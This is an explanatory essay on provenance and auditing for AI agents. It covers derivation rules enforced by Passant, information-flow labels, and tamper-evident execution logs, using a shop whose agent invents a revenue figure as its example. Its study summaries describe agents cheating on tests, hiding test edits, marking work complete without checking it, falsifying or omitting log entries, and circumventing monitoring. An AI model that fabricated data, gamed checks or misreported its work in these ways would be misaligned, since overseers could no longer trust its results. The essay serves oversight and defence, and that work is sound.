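The W3C vocabulary can record that one table derives from another, but applying a derivation rule requires knowing which rows each new row came from. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced a compact way to write this down. Each input row gets an identifier, and each output row gets a formula made of those identifiers. Multiplication means the query used rows together, as when it joins an order to a customer. Addition means the rows are alternatives, or that several of them contribute to one result.

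For example, the shop's export contains order 1002 twice. If the two copies are r2 and r3, the single row that remains after cleaning has the formula r2 + r3, because either copy would have produced it. If the shop then joined that row to customer c7, the joined row's formula would be (r2 + r3)·c7.

A formula holds more information than a list of contributing rows. In an example by Green and colleagues, two output rows both depend on input rows r and s, but their formulas are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The second formula means the query can produce the row in three ways, two that use s twice and one that uses r and s. If r turned out to be false, the second row would still be in the output because s alone is enough to produce it, but the first would not, because every term in its formula contains r.

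Summers and Wu use a query that joins two tables, T and S, and adds up a column of S. Row t1 of T matches rows s1 and s2 of S, which hold the values 3 and 4. The output row has this formula:

t1·s1 + t1·s2

Setting t1 = 1, to mark that the row exists, and s1 = 3 and s2 = 4 gives the query's answer:

1·3 + 1·4 = 7

But databases often don't run a query in the order it was written. An optimiser looks for a faster plan, and here it might add up S before joining it to T. The formula then becomes t1·(s1 + s2), which also gives 7. Inputs appear four times in the first formula but only three times in this one. A rule that required at least four appearances would accept the result under one plan and reject it under the other, and whoever wrote the rule couldn't know which plan the database would choose.

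Summers and Wu solve this by multiplying out the brackets and keeping only the resulting products, called monomials. Both plans then give the same two, t1·s1 and t1·s2. The monomials form a bag, which can contain the same monomial more than once. Each monomial describes one complete way input rows combined to produce the output. A rule treats the bag as a table with one row per monomial, so it can count users, add up amounts or compare dates without depending on the plan.

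### How the database rejects the meal

In the rule language that Summers and Wu designed, the limit on meals looks like this:

```
SOURCE Receipts
SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Receipts.cat <> 'Meal' OR Expenses.biz_use <= 0.5
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

`SOURCE` and `SINK` limit the rule to queries that read `Receipts` and write to `Expenses`. The constraint must hold for every row the query would write. `REMOVE` drops any row that fails and lets the others through, while the alternative, `KILL`, cancels the whole query.

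The rule that expenses must come from receipts uses `SOURCE REQUIRED`. `REQUIRED` makes a query fail if it doesn't read `Receipts`, such as one in which the agent types in an expense, whereas a rule with only `SOURCE` wouldn't apply to that query. The rule also requires each expense to have the same identifier as the receipt behind it, so the agent can't read one receipt and enter another.

A program called Passant rewrites each query before passing it to the database. For the limit on meals, it only has to add a filter. In simplified form:

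```
INSERT INTO Expenses
SELECT id, item, cost, biz_use
FROM (SELECT *, predictbizuse(*) AS biz_use FROM Receipts) AS r
WHERE cat <> 'Meal' OR biz_use <= 0.5
```

The expense for receipt 3 has a single monomial, r3, and the three rules treat it as follows:

1. The privacy rule asks for receipts from at least two users, and r3 belongs to one. The row passes anyway, because the rule exempts administrators and the example assumes that the agent has its user's administrator role.
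2. The rule on real receipts passes, because r3 contributed and the identifiers match.
3. The limit on meals fails, because r3 is a meal and the business share is over half. The filter drops the row, and the agent gets a warning.

The privacy rule names no sink, so it applies to every query that reads `Receipts`. Without the exemption for the administrator role, it would remove every expense, because each expense comes from a single user's receipt. People who write such rules therefore have to check how the rules work together.

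Rules about aggregates need slightly more work. If an analyst asks for average spending by category, Passant counts the distinct users in each category, drops any category with only one user, and then removes the count column. The database never has to store the formulas, and storing them could make a query up to 10,000 times slower.

### A rule for the revenue table

The shop could protect its revenue table with this rule:

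```
SOURCE REQUIRED clean_orders
SINK daily_revenue
CONSTRAINT clean_orders.day = daily_revenue.day
       AND sum(clean_orders.amount) = daily_revenue.revenue
ON FAIL KILL
```

Every revenue row must derive from at least one clean order. The language treats the comparison of days as a requirement that every contributing order have the same day as the new row. The orders' amounts must also add up to the revenue.

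| what the agent submits for 4 March | clean orders that contribute | result |
|---|---|---|
| 250, typed in as a value | none | rejected, because the required source is missing |
| 250, in a query that reads `clean_orders` but ignores its contents | all four | rejected, because the days don't match |
| the average of the orders on 3 and 5 March | 1003 and 1005 | rejected, because the orders come from two other days |
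| 130, typed in from the payment company's statement | none | rejected, although the figure is right |
| 190, after loading last year's file into `orders` with the year changed | last year's orders | accepted |

A rule that only required `clean_orders` as a source would accept the query that reads the table and ignores its contents, so the rule also needs the conditions on days and amounts. Those conditions also block the interpolated 250, which passed the static checks on the agent's Python code.

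The rule also rejects totals that the agent calculates correctly in Python from the orders and then inserts as values. DAPLab confirms that an expense with exactly the same values as a real receipt fails if the query didn't derive it from that receipt. Like a lineage parser, Passant can't distinguish a total calculated in Python from an invented one, so it blocks both. The agent has to do the sum in SQL, where the database can connect the total to the orders.

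The agent could still put an invented order into `clean_orders` and let the pipeline include it in the totals. To prevent that, the shop needs a similar rule that requires each clean order to match a row in `orders`. This would stop the invented order that got past the verifier on Bauplan, provided the cleaning step is an SQL query and not a Python function. No such rule can protect `orders` itself, because its rows come from a file and not from an earlier table. For that table, the shop has to rely on ordinary permissions that let only the nightly loading job write to it.

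A legitimate repair has to start with somebody loading the missing order of 130 into `orders`, ideally with a note of where it came from. The shop can't instead add a second rule that accepts a table of payments as a source, because a new row must satisfy every rule that applies to it.

This works only if the agent's queries go through Passant. Because Passant works outside the database, an agent with its own database password could connect directly and avoid every rule. The shop would have to keep the password out of the agent's reach, as with the proxy for a sandbox.

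### Speed, and a comparison with language models

Summers and Wu measured how much Passant slows queries on TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business queries. They chose a rule that never removes a row, because they expected such rules to slow queries the most. In the database DuckDB, their best method added less than 10% to the running time of every query but one. That query only checks whether a matching row exists. The database could normally stop at the first match, but Passant made it find them all. By contrast, recording provenance with an older rewriting method made some queries 20 to 750 times slower.

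They repeated the test on five database engines (DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server), and the average overhead was close to zero. In DAPLab's example, a query that took 100 milliseconds takes 100.11. Checking many similar rules can also take little computation. If a million users each set a minimum number of people whose data must be combined with theirs, Passant needs to check only the highest minimum.

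Many organisations would instead ask a language model whether a query is safe. Summers and Wu compared the two approaches on 13 TPC-H queries, with 1 to 32 simple rules such as "average quantity at most 30". The models received the query and the first 100 rows of its result. Ang and colleagues, including Summers and Wu, report that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per check with one such rule. The models' F1 score, which combines the share of violations they caught with the share of their alarms that were right, was only 0.4 out of a possible 1.

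DAPLab also tested newer models on the meal limit, using five queries that broke it and five that didn't. No model got more than half right, and GPT-5.5 got half right by rejecting every query.

These tests were very hard for the models, which saw only the query and part of the output and couldn't work out the average quantity behind a result from that. The tests show that this information isn't enough to check a derivation, but a model that could query the database might have done much better. In another of Summers and Wu's experiments, GPT-5.2 judged 1,000 updates that moved items from one stage of a process to another, about 30% of them illegally, and made no mistakes. Passant also made none and was about 100 times faster. Passant's advantage in speed is therefore better established than its advantage in accuracy, though a model's accuracy on one set of queries doesn't guarantee its accuracy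 on the next.

### Queries and steps the rules don't cover

The method works for monotonic queries, roughly those that build results from rows that are present, not from rows that are absent. Summers and Wu leave out subtraction between tables and recursion, partly because researchers haven't agreed on what provenance should mean for them. The method doesn't cover a query that lists the days without orders, since that query subtracts one set of days from another. The shop could still run the query to find the missing day, but couldn't set derivation rules for its result.

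The rules also cover only one query at a time. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a department's total travel expenses and then for the same total without one employee. Both answers combine several people's data, so both pass a privacy rule. But if the totals are 9,400 and 8,900, the employee must have claimed 500.

Intermediate tables cause a related problem, which DAPLab lists as unsolved. Suppose the tax agent copies the receipts into a temporary table and fills `Expenses` from there. The second query doesn't read `Receipts`, so the limit on meals doesn't apply to it. The rule on real receipts would block the query because it doesn't read the required source, but it would also block a legitimate pipeline that used a temporary table.

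An older system, DataLawyer, could enforce rules across several queries. As Upadhyaya, Balazinska and Suciu describe in *Automatic Enforcement of Data Use Policies with DataLawyer*, it logged who had run which queries and which rows had contributed to the results. One rule allowed at most ten students to query a hospital's patient table in any 14 days. Discarding log entries that no rule would need again cut the overhead to a few per cent of a query's running time in many cases, but Summers and Wu say that DataLawyer more than doubles the running time when a rule needs row-level provenance. Upadhyaya and colleagues meant the system to help honest users and warned that a patient, malicious user could extract the whole database without breaking a rule.

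Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2026), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, suggest concentrating on rules whose violations are permanent. For example, if a rule requires the smallest contributing value to stay above 10 and a query uses a 7, no later query can repair the violation. A system could therefore stop a sequence of queries as soon as one breaks such a rule.

Passant can't follow data into Python, files or prompts. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents' tool calls. The system gives every tool one table for its inputs and another for its outputs. When the agent calls a tool, the system treats the call as a new row in the input table and checks the rules before running the tool. A shopping agent asked to reorder a shirt can then buy only a product whose identifier appears in the results of its search of past orders.

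They tested this mainly against instructions that attackers had planted in emails and web pages. On one benchmark, the agent completed 61% of its tasks and no attack succeeded, though some of the rules relied on a language model to recognise planted instructions. Compared with no defence, ending a run at the first violation cut task success by 36.2%, giving a generic warning cut it by 10.5%, and explaining the broken rule and pointing the agent to the right data raised it by 6.5%.

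The extension connects many tool calls by comparing values, because nobody can observe how a language model derived one value from another. If the shop's agent tried to publish 240 as the revenue for 4 March, a rule that compared only amounts would find 240 in the results for 3 March and accept it. The system also can't trace what happens inside a tool, so a tool that runs Python would again hide the calculation.

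### Who writes the rules

A guarantee that the database will enforce a rule is only useful if the rule is right. Rules are easy to get wrong, and Summers and Wu's own paper contains an example. Because people label their receipts inconsistently, the paper suggests a version of the limit on meals that uses a language model to decide whether a receipt is for a meal. As printed, the rule accepts an expense if the business share is at most 50% or the model classifies the receipt as a meal. The second condition should be that the model classifies it as something other than a meal. The printed version would let the agent deduct the full cost of a meal and would remove legitimate non-meal expenses with a business share above 50%.

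Language models can draft rules, but people still have to check the drafts. For *Environment Steering*, Summers and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write rules for each task, starting from a few examples they had corrected by hand. Some of the rules were too strict, and one model that had completed nearly every task without rules did worse with them. Summers and Wu haven't yet studied how well people can use their language.

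### Labels for information flow

Researchers more often use labels to control what agents do with data. In information flow control, a system attaches labels to data, combines the labels when the data are mixed, and checks them before an action takes effect. For example, if Ana and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a report based on both. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which restrict where sensitive data may go, from integrity labels, which keep untrusted data from influencing important actions.

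Labels can follow data through programs that a database can't monitor. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the shell, where agents run arbitrary commands. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, records which files and websites it reads, and gives the command the combined label of everything it read. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished, then applies them if the labels allow it and otherwise prompts the user. It stores the labels with the files, so they still apply in later sessions.

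Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee that an action is safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but the agent's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a command-line benchmark, Flowsh needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and the completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

The drawback of labels is that they spread. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) explains that a single untrusted tool result in an agent's conversation makes everything after it untrusted. The paper's system, FIDES, reduces the problem by storing such results in variables, outside the text the model reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish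 anything.

Labels are also poor at catching invented data. If the shop trusts its manager's request and its own orders, a script that reads the orders but writes an invented total of 250 to a file still produces a trusted file. If the agent has also read a customer's comment, even a correct total becomes untrusted. A derivation rule on `daily_revenue` would reject the invented 250 in both cases, as long as the figure has to enter the table through a query that the rule covers.

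## Records of agent work that the agent cannot edit

A derivation rule covers only the queries that pass through it. If the agent's 250 reaches `daily_revenue` by another route, somebody has to work out afterwards where the number came from. To do that, they need an execution record, a log of the agent's tool calls, code, inputs and outputs that the system keeps and the agent can't edit.

### What an auditor needs from a record

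An auditor can use such a record if it has four properties. It covers every route the agent has to the data, the system writes it, nobody can alter it unnoticed, and it identifies the exact version of each table and file. Many organisations have only the agent's own summary and a git log:

| property | agent's summary | git log | execution record |
|---|---|---|---|
| covers every route to the data | only what the agent mentions | only files that somebody commits | yes, if the system records every point of access |
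| written by the system | no | partly, since the agent can supply the message and the author's name | yes |
| protected from change | no | partly, since people with enough rights can rewrite the history | yes, with the right safeguards |
| linked to exact data versions | rarely | versions of the code but not of the tables | yes, if the data store keeps versions |

The shop's agent might summarise its work as "Added the missing day; the refresh now passes." That is accurate, but it doesn't tell the manager that the agent made up the figure. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out that a git log shows what changed but not which model or tools made the change. They propose attaching a signed statement to each commit that lists the agent sessions and models involved and names a responsible person. They don't report using this design.

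*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) requires each log entry to permanently record which agent acted, its inputs and outputs at the time, and the action's place in the session. The output doesn't have to be reproducible, because an agent may give a different one on a rerun.

A common way to protect the entries is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if the data change. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

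hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n)

H is the function that computes the fingerprint, or hash. If someone later changes the 250 in entry 5 to 130, the stored hash of entry 5 no longer matches, and the mismatch carries through to every later entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the system should regularly store the latest one with an outside party.

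### Intact logs with missing entries

A hash chain can't show that the log was complete in the first place. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for securing agents' logs, explicitly leaves completeness out of its goals.

Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that checking an agent's log alone cannot rule out that the agent left something out of it. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends, and the log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The log is identical in both cases, so any check based only on the log must give the same result for both and can't confirm the claim without risking a mistake.

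A single unapproved email is enough to refute the claim that an agent sent only approved ones, but confirming the claim takes a record the agent doesn't control, such as the mail server's. For the shop, that record could be the database server's own log of writes. One write to `daily_revenue` from outside the pipeline would disprove a claim that every figure came through the pipeline, but confirming it would take a complete list of writes. *Auditable Agents* (2026) adds that a missing record can make a question undecidable. If the shop loses the database log for one night, it can't conclude that the agent bypassed the pipeline that night.

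Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that this second record is usually missing. An agent's log normally comes from its harness, the program that calls tools for the model. They had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and in every one only the harness wrote the record. One harness, SWE-agent, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs in one set, although nobody had tampered with them.

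They then made another harness falsify its own log in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply or adding a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain still passed verification every time. Careful readers were also unreliable in a separate test with 115 altered logs. The model that best told altered logs from clean ones noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean logs. Panels of three people noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

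A second log, kept by the sandbox, worked much better. It recorded what passed between the harness and the model, and a program compared it with the harness's own log. The program treated entries missing from the harness's log as omissions and entries found only there as fabrications. On runs by a model from a different company, with the rules fixed in advance, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean logs.

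Records are even less reliable when the agent runs the checks and writes down the results. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studied a set-up in which a supervising agent compared the project's files with a list of permitted changes after each block of work, and was supposed to stop if it found any other change. It flagged 11 of 247 checks and stopped in only four cases. Most of the flagged changes came from the researchers' own requests or from the computer's environment, so the agent may not have needed to stop for some of them. But it also recorded other changes that were not on the list as clean.

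The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Yue Zhao and colleagues, the requirement applies from December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them.

### How PROV-AGENT extends PROV

PROV-AGENT, by Souza and colleagues, extends PROV with types for the parts of an AI agent's work. A model call is an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response. A tool call is also an activity, and the PROV relation *wasInformedBy* links it to the model calls that led to it. Prompts and responses are entities, like tables and files, so one query can follow data through all of them.

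A developer adds a one-line marker above each tool's code to record the tool's inputs and outputs, and sends model calls through a wrapper that records the prompt, the response and the model's settings. If the developer forgets to mark a tool, its calls won't appear in the graph.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow modelled on metal 3D printing, in which an agent chooses a setting for each layer and each choice influences the next. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, then trace its effects through the later layers. The researchers didn't measure how complete or accurate the resulting graphs are.

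### The invented value as a graph

Suppose the shop records its agent this way. The agent reads version 41 of `daily_revenue`, then runs a script that inserts the row for 4 March and creates version 42:

```
used(read_table, daily_revenue_v41)
wasGeneratedBy(totals, read_table)

used(model_call, prompt)
wasGeneratedBy(script, model_call)

used(insert_row, script)
wasInformedBy(insert_row, model_call)
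wasGeneratedBy(row_4_march_v42, insert_row)
```

The prompt contains the manager's request and the existing totals, and the script contains the number 250. Tracing two of the table's rows back gives:

```
3 March, 240 <- sum_by_day <- clean_orders <- clean <- order 1003
4 March, 250 <- insert_row <- script <- model_call <- prompt
```

The 240 comes from an order, but no order is the source of the 250, which was produced by a script that the model wrote.

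A search for any connection would still link the 250 to real orders, because the prompt included the totals for the days on either side. Wang and colleagues therefore separate the full graph of a run from a narrower view that shows which evidence supports which claim. Where content may have passed from one item to another but the graph doesn't record any support, the narrower view shows only a "candidate" link, so the 250 would have only candidate links.

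The shop could list every figure whose value depends on a model call. The list would include the invented 250, but also the 130 if the agent had copied it from the payment company's statement. Somebody would have to check the recorded tool results to tell them apart, since those contain the 130, in the statement, but not the 250.

A complete record would contain evidence of all four shortcuts:

| shortcut | what the execution record contains |
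|---|---|
| substitution | the command that copied last year's file and changed the year |
| fabrication | the script or query with 250 typed in |
| bypass write | the insert, and the agent's earlier reading of the payment company's statement |
| check tampering | the edit to the check, even if the agent later reversed it |

The substitution is the clearest improvement over ordinary lineage, which traced the 190 to this year's export.

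### Rebuilding dependencies with AgentTrails

Organisations often have agent logs but no lineage graph. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, describe a prototype that builds one afterwards:

1. It lists each tool call and the outputs that the call produced, with identifiers such as file names and web addresses.
2. It links an output to a later call if that call's inputs contain one of the output's identifiers.
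3. It notes weaker matches, such as a shared value or column name, as possible links.
4. A language model suggests corrections, and the program accepts only those that fit the graph's format and the order of events.

The graph keeps exact links, possible links and the model's corrections distinct. If the shop's agent saved `revenue.csv` in one call and loaded it in another, the program would add an exact link. If the number 240 appeared in two places, the program could add only a possible link, because unrelated figures can have the same value.

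Wu and colleagues labelled 234 dependencies in ten logs by hand to test the program. They call the early results promising but haven't given accuracy figures. The program also can't recover a tool call that the harness never recorded.

### Links between sessions in everyday work

One agent session can also depend on another. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 coding sessions recorded on one developer's computer at Intel between April and October 2026. They found 24 pairs in which one session read a file that the other had been the last to change.

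A simpler rule, which links two sessions if the second starts within ten minutes of the first ending, found only 6 of the 24 links, though six of the seven pairs it flagged were correct. The median gap between one session writing a file and another reading it was 8.8 days. This comparison assumes the file-based method is correct, although a session can read a file without using its contents. Even so, if the shop's agent leaves an invented figure in a shared file, another agent may well pick it up a week later.

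The sessions also showed that an agent's own progress reports prove little. In 58% of cases where the agent edited files for a task and then marked it complete, it ran no check in between. Of the edits it requested, 1.1% never succeeded, so a log that records only requests would list changes that never happened.

Khan and Kumar K S's hash-chained log of the sessions took up a fifth of the space of the original logs. It leaves out prompts, commands and file contents, partly because the original logs for 16 of the 45 sessions contained what looked like passwords or access keys. From such a log, the shop could tell that a script had run but not that it contained the number 250. Kainan and Hershman's design avoids this problem because the signed statement contains only a fingerprint of each full log and the log's location. The shop could restrict access to the full logs and still detect any change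 to them.

### Does the record deter cheating or expose it?

Ghosh tested both questions with tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, where every pass is a cheat. A program outside the sandbox signed a record of each tool call. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the same 60 tasks with different sentences added to its instructions:

| added sentence | tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| none | 22 |
| an AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
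| a person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| do not special-case tests | 1 |

The system kept the same record in every condition, so the record didn't prevent cheating when nobody mentioned it. A plain rule worked at least as well as a warning about being watched. Ghosh can't tell whether the warnings worked through the threat of being caught or as reminders of the rules. In another test, Sonnet had a second command line that its instructions falsely described as unrecorded. It cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, but never through that command line.

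Ghosh tested detection on 55 cheats by three Claude models. A language model that read the full record caught all of them, while fixed rules applied to the record caught 27. But the record added little for these cheats, because the agents admitted them when Ghosh asked for a final report, and the language model caught all 55 from those reports alone.

The record mattered more when the agent removed evidence of what it had done. In three runs, Sonnet disabled a failing test, ran the tests and then restored the original, so the final files showed no sign of the change. The shop's agent could hide a change to the dashboard's check in the same way. In another test, a scripted agent rewrote its transcript and fooled a simple automatic judge, but the signed record still contained the deleted steps. Sonnet never changed its transcript in the 40 runs where it could.

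These were short programming tasks with one company's models, and every cheat took the same form, so the results don't show whether such warnings would stop an agent from inventing a missing day's revenue.

### Finding flaws with logs and code

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs help a reader find flaws in research by AI systems. They took papers from two such systems and looked for four flaws, including training on test data and reporting only the best results. For each flaw they used 200 examples, half with the flaw and half without, and they planted flaws by hand where too few occurred naturally. A language model then judged each example:

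| what the model received | accuracy | flaws it found | false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| the paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| the paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the papers alone were almost useless for finding these flaws. These are the paper's own figures, which are lower than those Kuznetsov and colleagues cite. When the researchers planted a case of training on test data, they also edited the logs to match, which may have made it easier to find. The experiment supplied logs and code together, so the overall figures don't separate their contributions.

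One run in an earlier part of the study resembles the shop's problem. The system had a dataset to use but created an artificial one instead, and wrote in its log that it did so to prototype faster. The finished paper didn't mention the swap, so only someone who read the log or the code could have discovered it.

### Does lineage make a result trustworthy?

A record can accurately describe a wrong calculation. The bug that counts order 1002 twice, for example, would leave a complete and correct lineage back to three rows of the export. The climate agent that switched to a different model configuration logged the change correctly, but the result was still an average of the wrong ensemble.

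A detailed record can also make people or models too confident. Dai and colleagues asked models to identify which of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share of such evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points.

Most of a long record will probably go unread. Khan and Kumar K S's 45 sessions produced more than 100,000 log entries. More material doesn't necessarily help readers, either. When Dai and colleagues also gave their model readers the sandbox's log, the models' success at naming the fault in a run changed by two points or less in the main set of runs. The same log was very effective when a program compared it with the harness's log. The shop would therefore do better to run a few fixed queries every night, such as one for figures with no path to an order, than to expect somebody to browse the graph.

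Detection may also come too late. A derivation rule can reject the 250 before it enters the table, but someone checking the record may find it only after the shop has ordered stock. Kainan and Hershman propose that the release system refuse any change without a valid signed statement. That catches missing records early, but a statement can be valid even if the agent's work was wrong.

The best reason to keep records is that they make errors repairable. When the missing file arrives and the true revenue turns out to be 130, the shop can trace the 250 forward to the stock forecast and the spreadsheet that the agent saved. On Bauplan, the saved code and table versions would already cover the steps that ran through the pipeline. The record also shows which request and model led to the 250, so the shop can change the instruction or add a check.

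Attribution has limits too. Yue Zhao and colleagues note that a record of an approval doesn't establish what the approver understood or who is legally responsible. If somebody reads the 250 off the dashboard and types it into an email, the records don't cover that step.
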